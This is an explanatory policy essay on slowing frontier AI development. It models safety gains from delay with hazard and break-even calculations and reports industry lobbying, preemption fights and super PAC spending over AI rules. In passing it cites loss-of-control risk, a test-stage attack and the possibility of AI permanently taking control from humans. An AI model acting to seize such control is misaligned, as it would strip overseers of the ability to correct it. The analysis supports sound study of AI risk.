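Software patching is the clearest case for a delay of months. Anthropic gave defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview before the public, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* puts the hold on public release at four months. A defender who uses such a model to find a flaw must still write a fix and get users to install it before attackers have a similar tool. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months on cyber tasks, so defenders may get a few more months before attackers can download something as good. But the hold did not keep everyone out, and nobody can observe the attacks that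 would have happened without it.

Audit capacity takes time to build. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) says the American government could order a simple pause with very little preparation. A system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk would need much more, because the assessors must learn to forecast what a company will do and to recognise when its staff are using AI for AI research. The Institute for Progress wants countries with national AI institutes to develop verification tools together. Governments can do much of this without slowing companies down, so it is a weak reason for delay by itself, though a better one if models are about to advance faster than assessors can keep up.

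### How much safety a month buys

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the value of time for safety research. In this model, an AI system poses a risk every month it operates, and each advance to a more capable system carries a further risk, however slowly the developer makes it. Slowing down adds months of operation without making the advances safer, so it slightly increases the total risk unless safety research advances in the meantime.

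In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent, an example taken from the AI Futures Project, to 40 percent. Gan adds up the risk over time as an accumulated hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75 percent chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. Each month of safety research at a laboratory's usual effort removes 8.3 percent of all remaining later hazard, so about 36 percent of it, or 0.493, is left after 12 months. Operating the existing AI model during the pause adds 0.018, which brings *H* to 0.511.

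The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of research productivity, with the chance of catastrophe at full speed still at 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| Twice Gan's figure | 17% |
| Gan's figure | 40% |
| Half | 57% |
| A quarter | 67% |
| Zero | 76% |

The calculation is not evidence that a year's delay would cut the risk to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 and 40 percent figures to illustrate a different policy, and Gan chose the productivity figure that connects them. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The calculation does show that the case for delay depends on that number at least as much as on the length of the delay.

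The benefit of a slower pace also depends on how developers use their chips while they wait. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that moves its capability-research chips to safety work learns 2.16 times as fast as usual. If it uses all its chips to serve customers, it learns half as fast as usual. More chips bring diminishing returns, however, and putting 20 times as much computing power into safety research makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

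A law could require AI companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research, but they would be tempted to relabel other work as safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests making them publish nearly everything they do with that computing power. A company that used it to make its models more capable would then be paying for research its rivals could use. But the rule might also keep safety researchers from testing a company's newest methods, because the company wouldn't want to reveal them. The group would therefore start with about 5 percent of computing power and raise the share to perhaps 25 percent if the rule worked.

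#### Slowing now or later

The AI Futures Project would rather have most of the delay come late, when the danger is greater and researchers have better AI to help them. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the 18-month takeoff, but a fixed limit on research computing adds most of its delay in the early, safer months.

Early research protects every later model. In Gan's scenario, waiting a month at the very start adds about 0.002 to the accumulated hazard and removes about 0.11. That comparison assumes that lessons from today's models still apply to much stronger ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. If the lessons go out of date quickly, the late months are worth far more, but only if a government can recognise them and act in time.

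### Learning by waiting or by using

Some economists argue that society should adopt a dangerous technology slowly even if it will probably turn out well. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and some of the sectors that have switched would then be unable to switch back. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds

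the chance of a disaster in the near future × the chance that the sector can't switch back × the lasting loss if it can't.

The planner's belief that a disaster is coming weakens as time passes without one. Suppose the planner starts by putting the chance at 20 percent and expects that a disaster, if one is coming, would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner would put the chance at about 8 percent. The planner should therefore let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the others later. With Acemoglu and Lensman's example numbers, full adoption takes about 40 years.

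If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because the damage grows with the technology's power. At the model's 4 percent discount rate, irreversible damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of about $71 if it grows at 2.6 percent, and $500 if it grows at 3.8 percent. This result requires the damage to be larger than the technology's output. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The 60-year figure is also high in large part because the growth rate almost equals the discount rate.

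Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of any damage it causes. One remedy is to keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until it looks safe enough. This is a good argument for staged release, but it supports limits on training only indirectly, because the model covers the use of a technology and not its development.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger by waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and argues that some harms appear only in use. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but still change how people behave once millions use it. In such cases, delaying deployment also delays discovery of the harm, which is half of Collingridge's dilemma.

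An example based on Gans's equations shows how much this matters. AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and if it is harmful, it also does damage of 3. The planner values the second period at 90 percent of the first. If there is a laboratory, it has a 50 percent chance of detecting the harm. The table gives the share of the economy that should adopt AI in the first period, depending on how likely the planner thinks harm is.

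| How people learn | Adoption can be undone, 30% chance of harm | Can be undone, 35% | Cannot be undone, 30% | Cannot be undone, 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They can't | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| From use | 100% | 100% | 59% | 46% |
| In a laboratory | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If people can learn about AI's harms only by using it, a slightly pessimistic planner should adopt it everywhere when adoption is reversible and in nearly half the economy when it isn't. If laboratory tests can reveal the harms, the same planner should wait whenever adoption is irreversible.

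Gans's argument therefore favours early use of hosted models much more than of open-weight ones, which nobody can recall. He mainly considers harms from which society can recover, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. People can't learn whether a system will kill everyone by using it. But the Hugging Face attack began in a test, so developers can discover at least some loss-of-control problems before release.

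A regulator may not know which kind of learning applies. Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) show that in this case, a speed limit that adapts to new evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee. This supports Amodei's preference for rules that an agency can adjust rather than a delay of fixed length.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and brings a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption (the growth rate divided by the risk). Jones puts this ratio at about 6 for an average American today, and it rises as people get richer.

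How fast the value of a year of life rises as people get richer depends on how much they value extra consumption when they already have a lot. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, they should run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, extra consumption loses its value faster, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should never start, because 10 percent growth divided by 2 percent risk is 5, which is below the starting value of 6.

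Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble that might also let people live longer. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because they stay valuable as people get richer. Someone who already has plenty gains little from more consumption but a great deal from another century of life.

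These limits assume a choice between using AI immediately and never using it, so a person who would accept a 29 percent risk might still prefer to wait a year if that made AI safer. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until safety research has brought the risk down. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to the model. Its original code missed the best answer in some cases, and after a correction in August 2025, the results showed that a pause was worthwhile in those cases.

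### A break-even for one year

Suppose a year's delay gives up benefits worth *B*, and a catastrophe would cause losses worth *L*. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than *B*/*L*.

Jones's figures let us measure both in years of consumption. He values the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million and yearly consumption at $40,000, so a death is as large a loss as 250 years of consumption. If a catastrophe killed everyone, *L* would be 250 years of consumption per person, counting only people alive now.

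In the first set of numbers, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. A year's delay leaves consumption about 8 percent lower in every later year, which adds up to a loss of 3.2 years of consumption over 40 years. One more person in 200 also dies because of the delay, which is equivalent to losing another 1.25 years of consumption per person.

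In the second set, AI is an ordinary technology that adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, the lower of the two figures Acemoglu and Lensman use, and saves no lives. Both sets use Gan's productivity figure for safety research.

| | Fast growth, serious danger | Ordinary technology |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a year's delay (*B*), in years of consumption | 4.45 | 0.24 |
| Cost of catastrophe (*L*), in years of consumption | 250 | 250 |
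| Break-even reduction in risk | 1.8 points | 0.10 points |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance after a year's delay | 3.8% | 0.04% |
| Reduction | 6.2 points | 0.06 points |
| Does the delay pay? | Yes | No |

Either answer is easy to reverse. In the first column, delay is no longer worthwhile if the chance at full speed is only 1 percent, or if safety research is a tenth as productive. In the second, delay becomes worthwhile if the chance at full speed is 0.2 percent. Counting future generations makes *L* larger, which favours delay in both columns.

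The size of the catastrophe matters just as much. If the worst AI could do was kill 1 percent of people, *L* would be 2.5 years of consumption, less than the cost of the delay in the first column. A year's delay would then not be justified even if it removed the whole risk. The break-even calculation supports a long delay mainly for people who think AI could kill most of humanity or permanently take control from humans.

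Jones points out that large benefits and large dangers probably come together, since both depend on very capable AI. Combining the first column's benefits with the second column's risk without a specific reason would therefore be a mistake.

When a cure is delayed, some patients die before it arrives. Amodei's father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. The first column probably overstates the loss from these deaths, because most people who die in a given year are old and would lose fewer than 40 years of life. But with a risk aversion of 2, the lost consumption shrinks to about 0.8 years, and deaths become the larger part of the total loss.

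### What happens when the wait ends

Companies can keep buying chips during a pause, and researchers keep having ideas. If all those chips and ideas are put to use when the pause ends, progress could catch up to where it would have been without the pause.

Gan's scenario shows how large this effect could be. In it, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. A laboratory that paused for a year would then have four times as much computing power. If it resumed work as before, it would finish in about 11 months the development that would otherwise have taken 18. The pause would have postponed the most capable AI by only about five months, and the last and most dangerous stretch would go by faster than it would have without the pause.

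A limit that continues after the pause can prevent this. The laboratory could match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety work or customers. The objection is therefore strong against a moratorium that simply expires, but much weaker against one followed by a cap on research computing. A cap can't stop people from finding more efficient methods, though, and the AI Futures Project expects them to keep doing so during a pause. Companies might also stockpile training data for when it ends. But a company that expected a long pause would have less reason to buy so many chips.

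#### Developers outside the rule

A delay moves some of the risk to developers that the rule doesn't cover, in China or below a legal threshold, which limits how long a delay is useful. Gan examines a regulator that promises to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to finish no more than 12 months late, after which a rival would catch up. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with every chip on safety research, that would take 17 of the 30 available months. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take 34 months, and the regulator couldn't keep both promises under any rule.

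One policy that does keep them spends the first year on safety research alone and then repeats the usual path of development. At the lowest research productivity for which it works, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. But customers get no AI services from the laboratory for 30 months. In the more favourable case where research is as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of safety work would be enough, and customers would lose about 4 percent of the value of five years of services.

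Lifland concludes that the United States can't get the years it needs without an international agreement. He would pause AI research now to show China that the offer is serious. If negotiations fail, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allows. That plan makes sense if alignment takes many years. If a few months of work on current models would remove most of the danger, the American lead is long enough to do that work without a treaty.

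#### Internal use during a release delay

If a developer delays a model's public release but keeps using it in-house, alignment researchers gain no extra time before the next model arrives, and the public loses the chance to discover problems through use.

The AI Futures Project proposes the reverse, in which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Customers would often get a model before the developer could use it to build the next one. The rule would hardly slow companies down if AI does little to speed up research, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement is near have less reason to oppose it. But it wouldn't give defenders time to patch their software before a model's release, so a model with dangerous hacking skills would also need a release delay. Anthropic has both paused general releases and postponed the full internal deployment of one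 frontier model, The Straits Times reports.

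## How industry money and lobbying shape the rules

The companies that would have to slow down under these proposals also help decide whether the proposals become law. Critics accuse them of two kinds of regulatory capture. Some think the industry blocks or weakens rules that would protect the public, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls "corrosive capture". Others, including David Sacks, think the leading laboratories want rules because the rules would hurt their rivals more. The economist George Stigler described this second kind in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that established companies often seek regulation to keep competitors out.

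Comparing what companies asked for with what they got is more useful than relying on their public statements, since a company can favour regulation in general and still oppose every bill.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a catastrophe, a ban that no American law in force today contains.

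OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also opposed it, though they had no AI models to protect. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it.

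In July 2024 Anthropic asked the legislature to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models from its bill and to stop the state from penalising poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Legislators largely agreed in August, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

Newsom vetoed it anyway. Besides his worry about smaller models, he objected that the bill ignored whether a model would be used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same computing threshold and doesn't distinguish between uses either, so these objections don't explain how it differs from the vetoed bill. It kept the safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but dropped the release ban, the shutdown requirement and the audits, and extended the reporting deadline to 15 days. Those changes fit the industry's complaints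 better than the governor's. They also fit the advice of an expert group he had appointed, which recommended more transparency, so lobbying may not have been the only cause.

New York also weakened its bill, the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $30 million. The amended act has no such ban and caps penalties at $3 million. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, news that Governor Hochul might water down the bill came shortly after an industry group began running advertisements against its sponsor, Alex Bores. But the group had spent only $118,350 on them by then, so direct lobbying and California's example are likelier explanations for the changes.

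### The fight over preemption

Companies that disliked state laws also asked Washington to override them. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed relief from state AI rules for developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban too. Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt, and 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed it. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

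Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. NOTUS attributes both defeats to bipartisan opposition. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome. The order couldn't repeal state laws, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

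The June 2026 discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered the industry a smaller concession, a three-year block on state laws about building models. States could still have regulated how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws.

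Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill to preempt only weaker state laws and may go ahead without Obernolte. Carson's side therefore seems to be winning this argument. The November election probably helped it more than the advertisements did, since Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

### Delay in Brussels

In Europe, companies first lobbied over what the AI Act should cover. TIME obtained documents showing that in 2022 OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for general-purpose models. Mistral, a French developer advised by a former French digital minister, had also argued against binding duties, but lawmakers kept them.

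In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems for two years. The 2026 amendments gave them much of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems, postponing most of those duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, so the delay gave companies almost no relief in their role as frontier developers.

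Lobbying is only part of the explanation. The technical standards were late, and the Commission said this left companies unable to comply in time. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, put technology companies' annual lobbying spending at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. Those figures cover every European digital law, and nobody has published the share spent on the AI Act.

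| Contest | What companies sought | What they got | What they failed to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Defeat of SB 1047 | A veto, then a law with no release ban or audit | Freedom from state rules |
| Preemption | One federal rulebook that overrides state laws | An executive order | A statute |
| European Union | A two-year pause | 12 to 16 months for high-risk duties | Any delay for general-purpose models |

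In the United States, companies have been much better at removing powers to stop a release than at avoiding disclosure.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

A month after the Senate rejected the ten-year ban, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network advocates a single federal framework that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, calls this the industry's central demand. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million.

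Carson and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart founded Public First to oppose it. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First's nonprofit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election filings for The Intercept, reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts could not pay for election work, while Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's policy work frees other donations for campaigns.

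#### Why the totals differ

In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its lead committee's first filing with the FEC, the federal election regulator, shows $50.3 million received by the end of 2025. Citation Needed's tracker, *Leading the Future*, totals the filings for the whole election, and a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit gives totals for both networks after the vote.

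| Network | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Over $140 million | Money its affiliates had raised or had promised, by its own account |
| | $80.8 million | Donations to its super PACs, from filings |
| | At least $54 million | Midterm spending, in NDTV Profit |
| | $37.3 million | Independent expenditures on 50 federal races, from Citation Needed |
| Public First | Over $63 million | Midterm spending, by its own account |

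An independent expenditure is money spent for or against a named candidate, so the category excludes staff, polling and general advertising about AI. A federal count also excludes spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on Florida's election for governor. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network had just over $20 million left. If it took in $80.8 million, it must have spent about $60 million, which is consistent with the total of "at least $54 million".

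The gap between $140 million and $80.8 million probably includes money given to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. It also includes another $25 million that Brockman promised but backed out of giving after OpenAI employees objected.

Public First's total of $63 million is harder to check. Stan cites a count of $79 million spent by all AI super PACs on House and Senate races. Subtracting Leading the Future's $37.3 million leaves about $42 million for everyone else, so at least a third of Public First's total must have gone to something the count doesn't include. The network also has a nonprofit parent with undisclosed donors. According to Citation Needed's *Networks*, the network's super PACs had reported raising $9.2 million by July but had already spent $20.8 million.

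In June, Fortune (2026) reported that groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups favouring innovation had spent $22 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, looked at the wider donations of the people behind Leading the Future. They count $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million from the Brockmans, most of it for Republicans.

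#### Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies that Public First spent about $13 million. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) puts pro-Bores spending at nearly $19 million, but it counts three AI-focused PACs.

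Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by any of these counts, and he came a close second. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's $8 million did not put an opponent of regulation in Congress. The spending may have shown other legislators the political risk of sponsoring a bill like RAISE, but it also mobilised safety advocates and lost the network donors. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said through a spokesman in October that he would not give again.

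#### What a win rate measures

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them (85 percent) had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59 percent) won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't mean it had more influence.

Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 25 percent chance. It can expect about 41 winners even if its money changes no votes. Measuring its effect would require estimating how much the spending raised each candidate's chances, which is hard outside close races.

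Safe seats raised the win rate of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. She thinks such groups back likely winners partly to inflate their win rates and reward loyalty.

Leading the Future avoided most close races in November. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The largest late exception was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Two of Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on her, and she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. The tracker's figure of $5.2 million covers all the network's spending on her. Public First's winners included Wiener, who will sit in Congress, and Manny Rutinel,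 an architect of Colorado's AI law.

Winning candidates also don't always vote as their donors hope. Byron Donalds, the Republican Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, wants federal guardrails.

The industry can still benefit from winning over relatively few members of Congress, since blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, so they would need at least four Republican votes and then the president's signature.

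Money seems to have been more effective in races for California's legislature, which passed both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026) reports that technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on those races, and that at least nine business-backed Democrats won. In one primary, interest groups spent $9.2 million to help a moderate beat a union leader who had led in her own polls. Most of that money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and a cryptocurrency billionaire. The two largest funds involved say they don't campaign on any particular issue, so it isn't clear how the new members will vote on frontier AI.

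#### What voters want

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56 percent in the same poll called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. But the question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have been worried about electricity bills and had no opinion on waiting periods. The Democratic wave also makes it hard to tell how many seats changed hands because of AI.

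A Gallup poll from September 2025 came closer to asking about slower deployment. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. This is strong support for some delay, but Gallup didn't ask how much delay people would accept or mention what they might have to give up.

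If legislators respond to opinions like these, the industry's money will buy less influence than it did when few people cared about AI. Leading the Future's advertisements suggest it knows this. In February, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) described the group's plan to advertise about the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI.

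### How influence works between elections

Elections are a small part of how companies influence policy. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how industry influences American AI rules and counted how many mentioned each channel of influence.

| Channel | Experts who raised it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions politicians discuss |
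| Advocacy | 13 | They lobby officials directly |
| Academic capture | 10 | They fund research or employ the researchers |
| Information management | 9 | They control what outsiders learn about their products |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to people they admire |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence press coverage |

These numbers don't measure how well each channel works, and 17 experts can't represent the whole field. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. The first two are forms of corrosive capture.

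Direct lobbying is the easiest channel of industry influence to measure in dollars. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* found that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026. *Tech Giants are Spending more than Ever to Shape California Politics* (Kimelman, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency companies spent $39 million in 2025 to influence lawmakers and policy in California.

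Agenda-setting is harder to trace, because the public may not know who is paying. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against big technology companies, cites a WIRED investigation of Build American AI. The nonprofit reportedly paid for promotion by TikTok and Instagram influencers who did not disclose that it was paid. Transformer found that several people running the campaign against state AI laws had worked for the same Republican consulting firm, Targeted Victory. Build American AI also sent candidates a questionnaire on AI policy. Such a questionnaire can influence candidates before anyone spends money, by signaling which answers might attract it.

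Developers probably influence frontier rules most through their control of information. A regulator setting a capability threshold needs to know what unreleased models can do, and only their developers know this. Amodei's embedded evaluators would weaken this advantage if they were independent.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators working alongside an AI company's employees would be independent. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them do, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If they earn as much, the money will come from people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. A law could reduce the problem by having a public agency pay evaluators from a levy on all developers, and by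 making evaluators wait before joining a company they had assessed.

### Blocking rules or shutting out rivals?

Carpenter's demanding standard for proving capture requires saying what the public interest is, then showing that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry worked to bring this about. In California, companies openly worked against SB 1047, and the later law was closer to what they wanted. But supporters and opponents of slowing disagree mainly about whether a release ban would have served the public. Someone who thinks Newsom was right to veto the bill will see the same events as ordinary democratic persuasion.

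Others claim that leading laboratories use safety rules against their competitors. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals "all benefit Anthropic", because they would make the whole industry do testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

The exemptions for smaller companies in the state laws and in Amodei's outline are evidence against part of Sacks's accusation, because a laboratory trying to keep start-ups out would oppose them. The draft bill that Sacks attributes to Anthropic is more consistent with his accusation, if its lower threshold would cover small companies.

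But the exemptions don't address Karpf's concern, which is Anthropic's advantage over other large laboratories. If Anthropic already spends $50 million a year on tests that a rival skips, a law requiring them costs Anthropic nothing extra and the rival $50 million. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Anthropic would gain little for its political effort, though, because $50 million is trivial to a company the size of OpenAI or Meta. A rule that slows everyone equally could be worth more to Anthropic, since it would help whichever company is ahead to stay there.

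The laboratories' records don't fit either claim neatly:

- Anthropic asked California to weaken SB 1047, endorsed SB 53, opposed the ten-year ban on enforcing state laws, and then drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws itself.
- OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and asked for relief from state rules, and its president helped fund Leading the Future. It now proposes shared limits on superintelligence.

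Spending records show little about how lobbying shapes the rules. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Federal lobbying reports must list the issues and bills a company lobbied on, but not which side it took. Two companies that each spent $1 million on a bill, one to strengthen it and the other to defeat it, could file almost identical reports.

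Better evidence would distinguish the two claims more clearly.

| Evidence | If industry is blocking rules | If leading laboratories are shutting out rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Changes they request in private | Weaker duties for everyone | Lower thresholds, and duties they already meet |
| Their view of exemptions for small firms | Support or indifference | Opposition |
| What happens after a law takes effect | Large laboratories change little | Fewer new developers enter |
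| Money spent by smaller rivals | On the same side as the leaders | Against the leaders |

Both claims could be true of different companies, or of one company at different times. A company might also be sincere about safety and still profit from the rules it supports. One test of its sincerity is whether it lobbies for a rule that would burden it more than its competitors. The waiting period may be such a rule for Anthropic, which depends heavily on automating its own research.

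Congress could make most of this evidence available by requiring companies to publish the bill text they propose and the changes they request. Even without such a rule, Trahan's rewrite will be an early test. According to Lau and colleagues, the rewrite would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic and OpenAI now want to limit. If either company asks Congress to weaken or remove those requirements, that request will be better evidence of what the company wants than its executives' essays.
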